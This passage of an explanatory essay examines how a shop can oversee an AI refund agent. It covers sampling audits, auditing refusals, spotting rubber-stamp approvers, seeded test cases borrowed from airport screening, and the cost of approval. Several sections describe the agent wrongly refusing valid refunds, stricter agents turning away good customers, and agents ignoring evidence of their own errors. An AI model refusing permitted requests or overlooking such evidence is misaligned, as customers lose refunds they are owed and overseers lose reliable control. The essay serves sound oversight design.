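Even the refunds that look safest should have some chance of being checked. Otherwise customers could learn which claims nobody checks, and the shop would miss problems it hadn't thought to look for.

### How many refunds to check

If a share p of refunds are bad, the chance that n randomly chosen refunds are all good is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a chance C of seeing at least one bad refund, the shop needs

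n = ln(1 − C) ÷ ln(1 − p)

OCC uses the same formula. If 2% of refunds are bad, the shop has to check 149 for a 95% chance of finding at least one bad one. At 1% it has to check 299, and at 0.5% it has to check 598. These numbers are almost the same whether the shop pays 2,000 refunds or two million.

One bad refund doesn't reveal how many others there are. To estimate a prevalence of about 2% to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, the shop needs

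n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ 0.01²

which is about 750 refunds. That would take four days at 200 a day.

Both sample sizes assume that the auditor recognises every bad refund. An auditor who recognises only half of them would need to check 299 refunds instead of 149 to have the same chance of finding a bad one. The shop would then estimate a prevalence of about 1% from a sample of 750, and a larger sample would make it more confident in the wrong figure. Auditors may well miss half, because they see bad refunds as rarely as approvers do and may read the same misleading summaries. The shop could check for this by giving 20 of its 200 daily cases a second review of 12 minutes each, at a cost of $120 a day.

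### What an audit earns

Suppose the shop audits a random 10% of its refunds, spending four minutes on each. The 200 reviews cost $400 a day and cover $262 of bad refunds. If the auditor catches half of these and the shop recovers 30% of the money, it gets back about $39 a day. Weighting the sample by refund amount would raise this to about $114, still far below the $400 cost.

On these figures, recoveries alone would pay for an audit only if the refund were larger than $667. This threshold is c ÷ (p × d × r), the break-even formula with the denominator multiplied by the recovery rate, r.

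Audits can save much more if they lead to a fix. Suppose the auditor finds several duplicate payments like the one for the cracked tank, and traces them to the agent's failure to open the refund history. The shop changes its software to check for earlier concessions before every payment. If this halves the value of bad payments, it saves $1,310 a day. Preventing 14% of their value would cover the audit's daily loss of $361. The savings continue even if the shop later audits less. A month of audits would cost about $10,800 after recoveries, and the savings from the fix would cover that in just over eight days.

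The OCC tells examiners to look for the root cause of each error and to consider whether several minor errors share a cause. An auditor should therefore report even a wrongly refunded $5 delivery charge, in case the agent is making the same mistake in every refund.

It is hard to confirm from random samples that a repair has worked. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 2% to 1%, the shop would need to audit about 2,300 refunds before the repair and 2,300 after it. For a known error, such as a duplicate payment, it can search all its records instead.

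Some audits won't lead to a fix. If most bad refunds go to customers who send convincing fake photographs, the agent may have followed the policy correctly each time. The audit can then save money mainly by discouraging those customers from trying again.

### Customers who keep claiming

If the shop audits 5% of refunds at random, someone who makes one bad claim will probably escape. Someone who makes 14 has a 51% chance that the auditor will look at one or more of them:

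1 − 0.95¹⁴ = 0.51

After recognising one bad claim, the auditor can look up the customer's other 13 claims. Spreading the claims over several accounts doesn't change their chance of being sampled, but it makes the rest harder to find.

The 51% is the chance that a bad claim is selected, and the auditor may still miss the problem. If auditors recognise only half of the bad claims they see, the chance of catching this customer falls to 30%. The customer would have to make 28 bad claims for that chance to reach 51%.

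Audits deter only people who know about them and have something to lose. If a shop audits 5% of refunds, catches half of the bad claims it audits and recovers 30% of the money from those it catches, someone who makes a bad $100 claim will repay 75 cents on average. A regular customer might worry more about losing access to instant refunds. The shop should be sure of its evidence before it removes that access, because a wrongly accused customer has a good reason to leave.

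### How hospitals responded to audits

Research on public spending gives some idea of how much audits can deter. Medicare, the US health insurance programme for elderly and disabled people, uses private firms to audit claims it has already paid. In 2011, it began letting them reclaim money for unnecessary hospital stays. Software flagged suspicious claims, then a nurse or medical coder usually read the patient's documents. Even with this targeting, 57% of the manual reviews in 2011 found no error, 37% found an overpayment, and 6% found an underpayment.

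Each audit firm covered its own region, and some were much more aggressive than others. *Monitoring for Waste* (Shi, 2023) compared nearby hospitals on opposite sides of the regional borders, before and after the change. When firms audited an extra percentage point of a hospital's admissions, it admitted about 2% fewer Medicare patients by 2012. Medicare saved $24–29 for every dollar it spent on the audits.

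About 89% of the savings came from admissions that no longer happened, and 11% from reclaimed payments. These figures take into account a settlement in which Medicare returned much of the reclaimed money to hospitals. If Medicare had kept it all, deterrence would still have accounted for 72% of the savings. Policymakers had counted only the reclaimed payments when they judged whether the programme was worth its cost. A shop would make the same mistake if it judged its audit by the $39 it recovered.

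Hospitals seem to have both billed more cautiously and improved their decisions. Those facing more audits were more likely to install software that checks whether an admission meets the insurer's rules. Admissions fell over two years and stayed low even after the audits slowed. Crackdowns on deliberate Medicare fraud have usually cut spending almost immediately, so Shi takes the slower fall in admissions as a sign that hospitals needed time to correct their mistakes. A shop can similarly respond to an audit by repairing its agent.

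The hospitals spent $178–218 on compliance for every $1,000 that Medicare saved. To test whether patients suffered, Shi used a later rule that made audits more likely for emergency patients who arrived just after midnight than for those who arrived just before. Hospitals admitted fewer of the patients who came after midnight, but these patients were no more likely to return within 30 days. The data didn't include deaths.

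A shop shouldn't expect $24 for every dollar it spends on audits. Hospitals bill Medicare every day and employ people to follow its rules, while many customers will never claim another refund. Deterrence also varies widely between settings. Shi cites a study of tax audits in which each dollar of corrections deterred only another 42 cents of underpayment.

### How ambulance companies responded to prosecution

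Deterrence can fail when people can take the money and disappear. *Ambulance Taxis* (Eliason, League and colleagues, 2025) studies ambulance companies that drove kidney patients to and from dialysis. Medicare covers these rides only if no other transport is safe, but companies billed it for many patients who could have gone by car. For years, Medicare paid the bills and the government prosecuted some of the companies afterwards. In December 2014, Medicare began requiring prior authorization in a few states, so companies there had to document a patient's medical need before Medicare would pay for regular rides.

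The researchers compared payments before and after each measure with payments in districts without it. Prior authorization cut payments by 68%. Criminal cases cut them by about 19%, though this estimate is less certain. Civil cases had no clear effect. The researchers found no evidence that prior authorization made patients miss dialysis or become sicker.

Prosecution probably failed because companies had little to fear from it. The researchers estimate that about 1,150 companies may have provided fraudulent rides between 2007 and 2014. A company had a 2.4% chance of facing a criminal case and a 3.8% chance of facing a civil one. In 27 cases with recovery records, the government had collected 51% of the money owed, and in 11 of them it had collected less than 20%. A company could spend the money and close before the government caught up with it.

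Lawsuits may work better against organisations that can't disappear. Shi cites research which found that whistleblower lawsuits deterred $7 of spending for every dollar of settlement, but Eliason and colleagues note that this research concerned large institutional providers. A shop's agent is more like a hospital, because it will still be there tomorrow and the shop can correct it, while a customer with a throwaway account is more like an ambulance company. In *Ambulance Taxis*, a summary for Microeconomic Insights, Eliason and colleagues argue that checks before payment are likely to work better than lawsuits when there are thousands of small offenders and penalties are hard to collect.

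But the study doesn't show that approval is better than a routine audit. Each lawsuit cost the government at least $250,000, so it could pursue only a few companies, while a shop can audit a refund for $2. Bad requests were also far more common than in the imaginary shop. Medicare rejected 65% of authorization requests in 2015. And one authorization could cover many rides, since patients who used the service took about 20 a month, while approving a refund covers only one payment.

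More recent figures are also weak evidence that prior authorization helps. GAO's *Improper Payments*, a 2026 report from the US government's spending watchdog, records a $2.9 billion fall in estimated improper payments in traditional Medicare. The health department attributes the fall to better controls on prior authorization. The estimates come from samples, so chance could explain part of the fall.

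### Using audits to guide approvers

Audits can also show approvers where to look. In SNAP, the US food-aid programme, state auditors re-examine a random sample of cases every month. They interview households again and record where each error occurred and what caused it. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA), which oversees the programme, uses the results to calculate how much states overpay and underpay. USDA (2026) gives a national error rate of 10.62% for fiscal year 2025. From October 2027, a 2025 law will require states with error rates of 6% or more to pay part of the cost of benefits, so states want to correct errors before they pay benefits.

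Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, used the audit records to simulate reviews before payment. One approach ranks cases with a statistical model trained on past audits, and reviewers then search the riskiest ones. Another uses a language model to flag specific discrepancies, such as a wage that doesn't match a payslip. The simulation assumes the following:

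| | Searching a risky case | Checking an AI flag |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 10 minutes for each part of the case | 5 minutes for each flag |
| Chance of correcting a real error | 50% | 80% |
| Errors it can find | Any in the parts searched | Only those visible in the documents |

In the combined approach, reviewers check the AI flags first, starting with the riskiest cases, and then search cases without flags. Of the 27 states and other jurisdictions at or above the 6% limit, this approach brought 26 below it. Risk scores alone did so for 25 and AI flags alone for 19. Where risk scores alone and the combined approach both succeeded, risk scores alone typically cost about seven times as much.

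The advantage depends partly on the simulation's assumptions, because no AI system read real case files. When Chohlas-Wood raised the assumed success rate of ordinary searches from 50% to 80%, the cost ratio fell from 7 to 2.8. The simulation also didn't measure whether reviews would delay benefits or lead to wrongful denials.

Even if a model flagged every case with an error and no others, relying on it alone would cost three times as much as the combined approach, because reviewers would still have to find the error in each case. Similarly, a note about an earlier $45 credit may help an approver more than a "high risk" label. The shop can use a random audit to learn which notes are worth adding. Approvers should still search some refunds that have no warnings, since a flag can't reveal a fact that isn't in the file.

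### Choosing between approval and audit

The choice depends on what the shop would lose by discovering a mistake after payment.

| Consideration | Better suited to approval | Better suited to audit |
|---|---|---|
| Can the shop reverse the payment? | A refund to a card | A store credit that the customer hasn't spent |
| How large is it? | $2,000 for a café's espresso machine | $25 for a late delivery |
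| How fast could the problem spread? | A new trick for obtaining large refunds | Occasional mistakes at a steady rate |
| Can the shop find the customer again? | A guest with no account | A business that pays a monthly invoice |

An audit can pay for itself on smaller amounts when payments are easier to reverse. If the shop could cancel 90% of the value of bad credits, recoveries would cover the cost of auditing credits above $222, compared with $667 for refunds with 30% recovery. The auditor would have to work quickly, before customers spent the credits.

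Approval helps against a fast-spreading problem only if the requests reach an approver. Suppose a customer discovers a trick that produces a $100 refund, and the number of claims doubles every day. The shop would pay 127 claims in the first week without approval, because each is below its $200 approval threshold. An auditor who checked 5% of refunds each day and recognised half of the bad ones would have a more than 50% chance of finding the trick by the fifth day, after 31 claims. The shop could then require approval for that type of claim until it had fixed the problem. If the auditor waited until the end of the second week, the shop could have received more than 16,000 claims, so it also needs an automatic limit on total payments.

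A $60 refund to a guest is hard to recover, but it is usually too small to justify a review. The shop could pay most of these refunds immediately, audit a sample, and require approval only when there are other warning signs, such as several claims from one address.

### Auditing refusals

An audit of payments misses any customer who was due a refund and got nothing. SNAP's payment audits have the same gap because they sample only households that receive benefits. The government therefore checks a separate sample of cases in which states denied, ended or suspended benefits. In fiscal year 2023, USDA found errors in 44.5% of these cases. That figure includes unclear notices, late decisions and procedural mistakes, so many of the households may not have been due any money. USDA's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* shows that error rates varied widely by state in 2024, with 82.3% in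 Georgia and 18.4% in Idaho.

A shop should sample the agent's refusals as well as the approver's, because the agent may turn away many customers whose requests never reach a person. The sample should also include customers who accepted less than they asked for, such as someone who took $199 for a $400 machine.

Suppose the agent refuses 200 requests a day and 5% of those customers were due a refund. If each wrong refusal costs the shop $50, it loses $500 a day. Auditing ten refusals a day would cost $20. After 30 days, the shop could estimate the share of wrong refusals to within about 2.5 percentage points.

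Wrong refusals are also easier to correct than bad payments. The shop can pay the customer and apologise, and it may keep their business if it does so within a day or two.

Auditing refusals also shows whether an agent made stricter to reduce bad payments has started to refuse many good customers. An audit of payments alone would show only the drop in bad payments.

### Combining approval and audits

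The imaginary shop could require human approval for card refunds above about $460, the break-even amount after allowing for delay, wrong refusals and recovery. It could also require approval for smaller requests that come from risky accounts or push a customer's running total over a limit. The agent would pay all other valid claims immediately.

Each morning, an auditor could check 20 random payments, 30 payments chosen by risk and 10 refusals. At four minutes each, this would take four hours and cost $120. The random sample would reach 149 payments in eight days and 600 in a month. If the auditor recognised every bad refund, 600 payments would be enough to estimate a 2% rate of bad refunds to within about 1.1 percentage points.

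The random sample should include payments the approver passed, so the shop learns about some of the approver's misses. An auditor other than the approver should check these. The sample would also cover refunds below the approval threshold. If the auditor found that 10% of refunds for one product were bad, the shop could lower the threshold for that product.

The shop should audit more whenever it changes the agent or the refund policy. On the first day of a new version, it could check 149 random refunds for about $300. If the new version made a recognisable mistake in 2% of refunds, the auditor would have a 95% chance of seeing it by the next morning.

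## Telling a real review from a rubber stamp

A post-payment audit would find few of the approver's mistakes. With a $200 threshold and 20 random checks a day, the auditor would see about 35 refunds a month that the approver had passed, and usually none of them would be bad. A manager can check the approval rate sooner but would learn very little from it. When 98% of requests are good, someone who ignores the files and refuses one request in 50 at random has the same approval rate as a perfect approver, but stops only 2% of the bad ones. Even an approver who passes all 120 requests in a day may have done nothing wrong, because there is a 9% chance that none of them was bad.

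A rubber-stamping approver is as likely to refuse a good request as a bad one, so subtracting their wrong-refusal rate from their catch rate gives about zero. For the approver in the break-even examples, who catches 50% of bad requests and refuses 2% of good ones, the difference is 48 percentage points. To calculate this, the shop needs some requests whose correct answers it already knows, because the ordinary log provides only indirect clues.

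### Clues in the log

| Measure | How a careless approver can look good | How a careful approver can look bad |
|---|---|---|
| Time per decision | Leaves the card open while doing something else | Recognises a simple case at once |
| Records opened | Clicks through them without reading | Finds the deciding fact in the first one |
| Edits and refusals | Refuses a few requests at random | Has a day with no bad requests |
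| Agreement with a second reviewer | Approves everything when nearly all requests are good | Notices something the second reviewer missed |
| Long runs of approvals | Breaks each run with an occasional refusal | Receives a long run of good requests |

Review time is most informative at the extremes. Someone who approves a $400 refund in three seconds can't have read four records, but someone who takes four minutes may have been answering a message. Review time should be measured from when the approver opens the request, so that it excludes time in the queue. An average can also hide large differences between reviews. An approver who spends ten seconds on half of the requests and nearly eight minutes on the rest averages about four minutes.

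Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether people take longer to review more complex cases and ask for more information when the stakes are higher. If a file with nine records takes no longer to review than one with two, the approver probably isn't reading most of it. The log of opened records can then show what the approver could not have known, such as the $45 credit in the cracked-tank case.

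Refusals are better evidence of real review when the approver cites a record as the reason and someone else confirms that reason. Setting a target for the number of refusals would be a mistake. Mitchell and colleagues warn that measures of scrutiny are subject to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to lose its value once people aim at it. An approver whose manager expects a 2% refusal rate can meet it by turning away two or three customers a day, whether or not the refusals are justified.

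In a blind second review, another person judges the same records without seeing the first decision. The overall rate of agreement is misleading, because someone who approves everything will agree with a perfect reviewer 98% of the time. The shop should look only at the requests the second reviewer would refuse and count how many the approver also refused. But if the shop repeated 5% of its reviews, it would recheck about 180 requests a month, and only three or four of them would be bad.

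Yu and colleagues propose that software teams audit long runs of approvals by one reviewer. The run that triggers an audit has to be long enough that it rarely happens by chance. An approver who refuses 3% of requests will approve 150 in a row about once a month at this shop, but 300 in a row about once in seven years.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft about agents in banks and similar firms, proposes judging approval by several measures together: the time to approval, the rates of edits and refusals, the quality of a sample of reviews, and whether the screen shows what the action will affect and its consequences. If the log shows that people accept proposals by reflex, the draft would classify the agent as one that works alone and asks for help only when it is unsure, even if its settings require approval for every action.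 A firm could then not claim human control based on its settings alone. But the draft gives no cut-offs, and it lists which log patterns show careful review as a question for research.

### Fake weapons in real luggage

Hsu and colleagues also recommend sending approvers some wrong proposals and blocking those proposals before they take effect. For refunds, the firm would place a known bad request, called a seeded test case, in the queue to see whether the approver stops it. Airports have used the same idea for more than 20 years.

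Airport security uses threat image projection, in which software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the scan of a real passenger's bag, usually for 1–4% of bags. A security officer who suspects a weapon presses a button and immediately learns whether the software put it there. If it did, the officer examines the bag again without the fake weapon. EU rules require extra training for officers who find too few of the fake weapons.

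In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed four years of results from one European airport, covering 728 officers and about 1.2 million fake threats. They compared officers' scores on the fake threats with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people working for the airport tried to carry real prohibited items through security. When an officer's score was one standard deviation higher, the odds of finding the real item were about one and a half times as high. The scores therefore helped to distinguish better officers from worse ones, but they exaggerated how much officers would catch, because officers found a smaller share of the real items (79%) than of the fake ones.

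Scores rose over the four years. The officers may have improved, or they may have recognised images they had seen before, since the airport was replacing as little as a tenth of the images each year. The study had no comparison group that worked without fake threats, so it can't show whether the system helped officers find more real weapons. The researchers also couldn't measure false alarms, because many of the bags that officers rejected contained ordinary forbidden items such as large bottles.

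### Building a test refund

The easiest way to write a realistic test is to start with a bad request that an audit has already found, then change the names, dates and product. The shop might turn the cracked-tank case into one about a $380 grinder, with a $60 credit given for the same fault a week earlier. The deciding fact has to be in a record that the approver can open, and a colleague should read the finished file to confirm that the policy requires a refusal. The agent should handle the invented customer's messages, so that its summary looks like any other. If the agent spots the credit and refuses the request, the case has tested the agent, and the shop needs another one to test the approver.

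Approvers may recognise a test for the wrong reason, such as an order number out of sequence or a customer with no history. Airports have the same problem when software tests screeners by adding images of weapons to X-rays of baggage. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 officers rated 600 such images from their airport and judged that 34% had a visual flaw or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of the images when the software had put the weapon among loose items in a tray, but only 8% when it had put the weapon in a bag.

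In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) then tested 83 other officers on these images. Weapons that lay at an odd angle to everything around them were easier to find. The researchers estimate that without that flaw, officers at the airport would have missed 12.8% of the fake threats instead of 11.7%. A few clumsy test refunds probably won't ruin the results, as long as most are convincing.

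To block payment, the shop can keep a list of test cases that neither the agent nor the approver can see. The payment software rejects anything on the list, even if the approver accepts it. Before the first real test, someone should approve a test refund and check that no money moves. The block should also cover store credits, customer emails and stock records. The shop also has to leave the tests out of its refund statistics, or it will count rejected test refunds as savings.

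Three tests a day would make up 2.4% of the approver's queue, which is within the range that airports use. They would cost $6 a day in wages and raise the mean wait with a single approver from 16 minutes to about 18. They should arrive at random times. They would also more than double the share of bad requests in the queue, which should weaken the low-prevalence effect, so the approver might do better with the tests than without them. The shop should also add some valid requests that look odd, to measure wrong refusals and keep the feedback balanced.

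After an approver decides a test case, the screen can reveal that it was a test and show the record that determines the right answer. Approvers should know in advance that the shop runs tests, but not which cases they are. The shop can also test the agent, the threshold and the approver together by having a colleague covertly pose as a customer and request a refund that isn't due.

### How much a score means

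Suppose the approver stops 14 of 20 test cases, or 70%. Let n be the number of tests and s the share stopped. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the range of true catch rates that are reasonably consistent with the result:

(s + z² ÷ 2n ± z × √[s × (1 − s) ÷ n + z² ÷ 4n²]) ÷ (1 + z² ÷ n)

For 95% confidence, z is 1.96.

| Tests | Stopped | Time needed at three a day | 95% interval for the catch rate |
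|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14 | One week | 48% to 85% |
| 90 | 63 | One month | 60% to 78% |
| 200 | 140 | About ten weeks | 63% to 76% |

After a week, the shop can't tell whether its approver misses half of such cases or one in seven, but it can recognise a rubber stamp much sooner. An approver who catches half of the tests would miss five in a row only 3% of the time, and ten in a row about once in 1,000 attempts.

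Comparing approvers takes more tests. Buser and colleagues calculated the reliability of officers' scores, which is the share of variation between officers that reflects real differences rather than luck. About 100 fake threats per officer gave a reliability of 0.7 when the images were hard enough. They consider this adequate for a first impression, but recommend at least 0.8 if a low score has consequences for the officer. Reaching 0.8 took 159 images per officer in the first half-year and 324 in the last, when scores were so high that officers barely differed.

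If a test has reliability R, a test k times as long has reliability

R′ = k × R ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × R)

If 100 refund tests also gave a reliability of 0.7, 20 tests would give 0.32, and about two-thirds of the variation between approvers' scores would be luck. If a shop retrained everyone who caught 12 or fewer out of 20, an approver with a true catch rate of 70% would have nearly a one-in-four chance of being retrained.

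### Signatures by the thousand

Sometimes the number of decisions is enough to show, without a test, that nobody examined the cases. In 2023, ProPublica reported on PXDX, a system at the US health insurer Cigna. An algorithm flagged claims in which the treatment didn't match the diagnosis, and company doctors signed the denials in batches. According to internal documents, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One former Cigna doctor said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time".

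One doctor rejected 121,000 claims in those two months. That would take about 40 hours at 1.2 seconds per claim, but more than 8,000 hours, or about four years of full-time work, at four minutes per claim. Any firm can do the same calculation from its own log by multiplying the number of decisions each approver made by the shortest time anyone could take to read a file.

Neither the speed of the denials nor the small number of appeals shows whether the denials were right. The algorithm may have applied Cigna's coverage rules correctly, and Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. One who did, a doctor billed $350 for a vitamin D test, won only when an independent reviewer examined the file seven months after the test.

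Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. The company also disputed the 1.2-second figure in *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a filing in a lawsuit by patients. It said doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial.

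In March 2025, a federal judge in California dismissed the patients' main claim, for unpaid benefits, but let part of the case continue, as Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025) reports. The surviving claims allege that Cigna breached its duty to members and violated California's unfair competition law. By August 2026, Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The two sides had not yet argued whether the case could proceed on behalf of all affected patients, and the court had not ruled on whether the reviews were adequate.

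US mortgage companies had a similar scandal around 2010, known as "robo-signing". To repossess a home, a lender in many states had to give the court a sworn statement from someone who had checked the facts of the loan. An employee of GMAC Mortgage testified to signing about 10,000 foreclosure documents a month, roughly one a minute during working hours, without checking their contents. Several large lenders suspended foreclosures. In 2012, five mortgage companies agreed to a settlement of about $25 billion with the federal government and 49 states over robo-signing and other abuses.

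Many of those borrowers probably had missed payments, just as most refunds are due whether or not anyone reads the file. A process like this can run for years without obvious trouble because most of the decisions being signed are correct.

### Pace, breaks and rotation

Researchers have tested a few remedies that firms might try. European rules limit airport officers to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray screening. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023), in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, let 22 officers continue for up to 60 minutes over a four-month trial, while 19 others kept to the usual limit. The longer sessions didn't reduce detection when bags arrived at a low or average rate. When the pace was high, officers sped up and missed more fake threats as the session went on. An earlier study they cite found the same pattern, with detection falling from 94% to 87% after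 30 minutes at a fast pace. Officers in the trial could stop when they felt tired, and their sessions averaged 35 minutes, so the results are weaker evidence about people who have to continue.

These studies suggest that a firm should worry about how fast its approvers work before how long they work. A refund approver handles perhaps 15 cases an hour, far fewer than an airport officer, but may also rush when the queue grows. A cap on reviews per hour would prevent that, but customers would wait longer unless the shop added a second approver or raised its threshold for review.

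The evidence that breaks help approvers catch more errors is weaker. In the simulated screening task in *Why stop after 20 minutes?*, officers who took a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes detected no more over an hour than those who worked straight through, but they felt less distress. The lower distress is a good reason to offer breaks. Approvers also work much longer than an hour a day, so breaks might improve detection over a full shift.

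Other remedies are still proposals. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating people between tasks, sharing long or high-stakes work across shifts, and having people regularly do the underlying task without AI. They draw on research from other fields but didn't test these measures on people who approve agents' actions. Yu and colleagues also suggest rotation but didn't test it. Rotation could reduce monotony, but each approver would see fewer test cases and might know the refund policy less well.

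The shop could have its approver practice by deciding three cases a week from the records alone, at a cost of $6, and then reveal what the agent proposed. If the approver often withdraws correct refusals after seeing the proposals, automation bias is the problem. If the approver misses the same facts without the agent, better training or clearer records would help more.

### Who gets the blame

Approvers also respond to what happens to them after a mistake. Complaints about refusals already push them towards approving, and a manager who watches only the queue adds to the pressure. Cigna sent its doctors a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared PXDX cases. ProPublica doesn't report how the scorecards affected the doctors.

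Approvers who are blamed only for bad payments can protect themselves by refusing anything unusual. That can cost the shop more than missing half of the bad requests, as in the signal detection example. Before blaming an approver for a bad payment or a wrong refusal, the shop should check whether the deciding fact was in the file and whether the approver had time to find it. If not, whoever designed the card or set the workload is responsible. The same is true of a slow queue, since approvers don't decide how many people work on it.

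Mitchell and colleagues add that the person who approves an action shouldn't benefit from approving it. A support team leader whose bonus depends on customer ratings has a reason to approve every refund, so a shop might have someone in finance review refunds instead. But finance staff who earn bonuses for cutting refunds would have a reason to reject them.

Mitchell and colleagues point out that monitoring approvers is workplace surveillance, and that firms may later use the data for other purposes. Hsu and colleagues call for labour protections and safeguards against punitive use. If a low score threatens someone's job, approvers have a reason to warn each other about tests and to concentrate on spotting them rather than bad proposals. The shop could instead respond to several misses with a break, a change of task or retraining, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest. If most of its approvers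 miss the same test, it should change the card.

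## What approval costs and what savings remain

Approvers, training and tests all cost money. A firm that uses an agent to save on support staff may spend much of that saving on checking the agent's work.

### A day's account

Suppose a support worker paid $30 an hour would spend six minutes on each refund request. The shop's agent then saves $3 per request, or $6,000 a day on 2,000 requests. If an approver at the same wage spends four minutes on every request, review costs $4,000 a day, two-thirds of the saving. Reviewing only refunds above $50 costs $1,200 a day, and reviewing only those above $200 costs $240.

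The shop has to pay approvers for the whole shift, including when the queue is empty. Reviewing refunds above $50 takes five approvers and costs $1,500 a day, while reviewing only those above $200 takes one and costs $300. Reviewing everything would take at least 14 approvers and cost at least $4,200.

The figures for the catch rate, wrong refusals, recovery and delay are the same as in the earlier examples. The 50 cents for delay includes about 25 cents per request for repeat contacts, assuming a quarter of waiting customers ask about their refund.

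The daily audit costs $120 and three test cases cost $6. Training adds $1,200 per approver for a paid 40-hour week, or about $5 a day if the approver then works for 250 days.

| Per day | No approval | Above $200 | Above $50 | All refunds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support work saved | $6,000 | $6,000 | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| Approvers' wages | $0 | −$300 | −$1,500 | −$4,200 |
| Delay and repeat contacts | $0 | −$60 | −$290 | −$980 |
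| Wrong refusals | $0 | −$120 | −$590 | −$1,960 |
| Training, tests and audit | −$120 | −$130 | −$150 | −$190 |
| Bad payments stopped | $0 | +$360 | +$720 | +$980 |
| What remains | $5,880 | $5,750 | $4,190 | −$350 |

Reviewing every refund would cost the shop $350 more than the agent saves. Wages are the largest cost, but wrong refusals cost nearly half as much and don't appear in the payroll.

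Reviewing the refunds above $200 also leaves the shop slightly worse off than paying them all without review. But if prevalence were 9% and the catch and wrong-refusal rates stayed the same, review would leave the shop more than $1,100 a day better off.

The table leaves out the bad payments that still get through, because the support staff the agent replaced would have made some of them too. If those staff would have stopped half of all bad requests, using the agent instead costs the shop another $980 a day, and every column should be lower by that amount, though their order would stay the same.

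### Paying someone to be available

With a $200 threshold, the single approver is idle for a fifth of the shift, so each review costs $2.50 when idle time is included. That raises the break-even amount from about $463 to $529.

A second approver would cost another $300 a day and cut the mean wait from 16 minutes to 46 seconds, which works out to about $10 for each hour of customer waiting avoided. But by the shop's figures, delay at this threshold costs only about $60 a day in total, so a second approver isn't worth hiring for speed alone unless waiting does much more harm than the shop assumes. Keeping one person on duty around the clock would cost $720 a day, or $6 for each of the same 120 reviews.

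Approvals cost less when they are given to someone who already has other work. Suppose 30 of the shop's refunds each day are above $460 and average $700. Reviewing them takes two hours and prevents about $160 in bad payments. After the cost of the two hours, the delay and the wrong refusals, the shop gains about $50 a day if someone in the finance team does the reviews, but loses about $190 a day if it hires a person who does nothing else.

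The $50 gain would disappear, though, if those other tasks reduced the approver's catch rate from 50% to 33%.

### How much review a target needs

A firm could instead decide how many bad payments it will tolerate and pay for enough reviews to meet that target. Suppose the shop reviews a random share v of its refunds, and t is the share of all requests that are bad and still get paid. Then

t = p × (1 − v × d)

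so the share it has to review is

v = (1 − t ÷ p) ÷ d

If 2% of refund requests are bad and approvers catch half of the bad ones they review, the shop has to review half of all requests, or 1,000 a day, to reduce bad refunds to 1.5% of requests. To reach 1%, it has to review every request. It can't get below 1% with one review per request, however many approvers it hires.

If the target concerns money, the shop can start with the largest refunds. The last column shows the extra wages paid for each additional dollar of bad payments stopped, before counting recoveries.

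| Refunds reviewed | Share of bad money stopped | Approvers' wages per day | Extra wages per extra dollar stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above $200 | 18% | $300 | $0.63 |
| Above $50 | 37% | $1,500 | $2.50 |
| All | 50% | $4,200 | $7.71 |

Meeting a strict target through review soon becomes very expensive, and the shop may do better to improve the agent. If improvements cut the share of bad requests from 2% to 1.2%, the shop could meet the 1% target by reviewing a third of its refunds instead of all of them, as long as the approver's catch rate didn't fall when bad requests became rarer.

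Some repairs may take little effort, because an agent's own records often contain evidence of its mistake. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The errors started at a median of 18% of the way through the run, whereas a refund approver sees only the proposal at the end.

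Controls such as automated checkers that read the neglected evidence could have addressed most of these failures. But such evidence is easier to find after a known failure than before it. A language model did the analysis, and most of the runs were attempts to answer difficult questions, so the percentages may be quite different for refunds.

### What Klarna has reported

The $3 saving is an assumption, but some firms have published figures to compare it with. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, has an AI assistant that answers customers' questions and helps with refunds and returns. In February 2024, Klarna announced that the assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time agents (Fortune, 2024).

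OpenAI, which worked with Klarna on the assistant, reports that the assistant had 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of Klarna's customer service chats. It also reports that customers finished in less than two minutes instead of 11, made 25% fewer repeat inquiries and were about as satisfied as they were with human agents. Klarna expected the assistant to improve its 2024 profit by $40 million.

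Klarna's $40 million would be about $1.45 per conversation if the first month's volume had continued all year. At that rate, the coffee machine shop would save $2,900 a day instead of $6,000. It would keep $2,650 of that if it reviewed refunds above $200, but only $1,090 if it reviewed those above $50. Many of Klarna's conversations were probably simpler than a refund request, so the saving on a refund could be larger.

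In May 2025, Klarna began hiring people for customer service again. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had put too much weight on cost, and that "what you end up having is lower quality". PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* dates the interview to 8 May. The recruits would work remotely in what Siemiatkowski called an "Uber-type" arrangement, and Klarna hoped they would eventually replace a few thousand outsourced agents. It also wanted customers to always be able to reach a person. Klarna's AI assistant was still handling two-thirds of inquiries, according to CX Dive, a trade news site.

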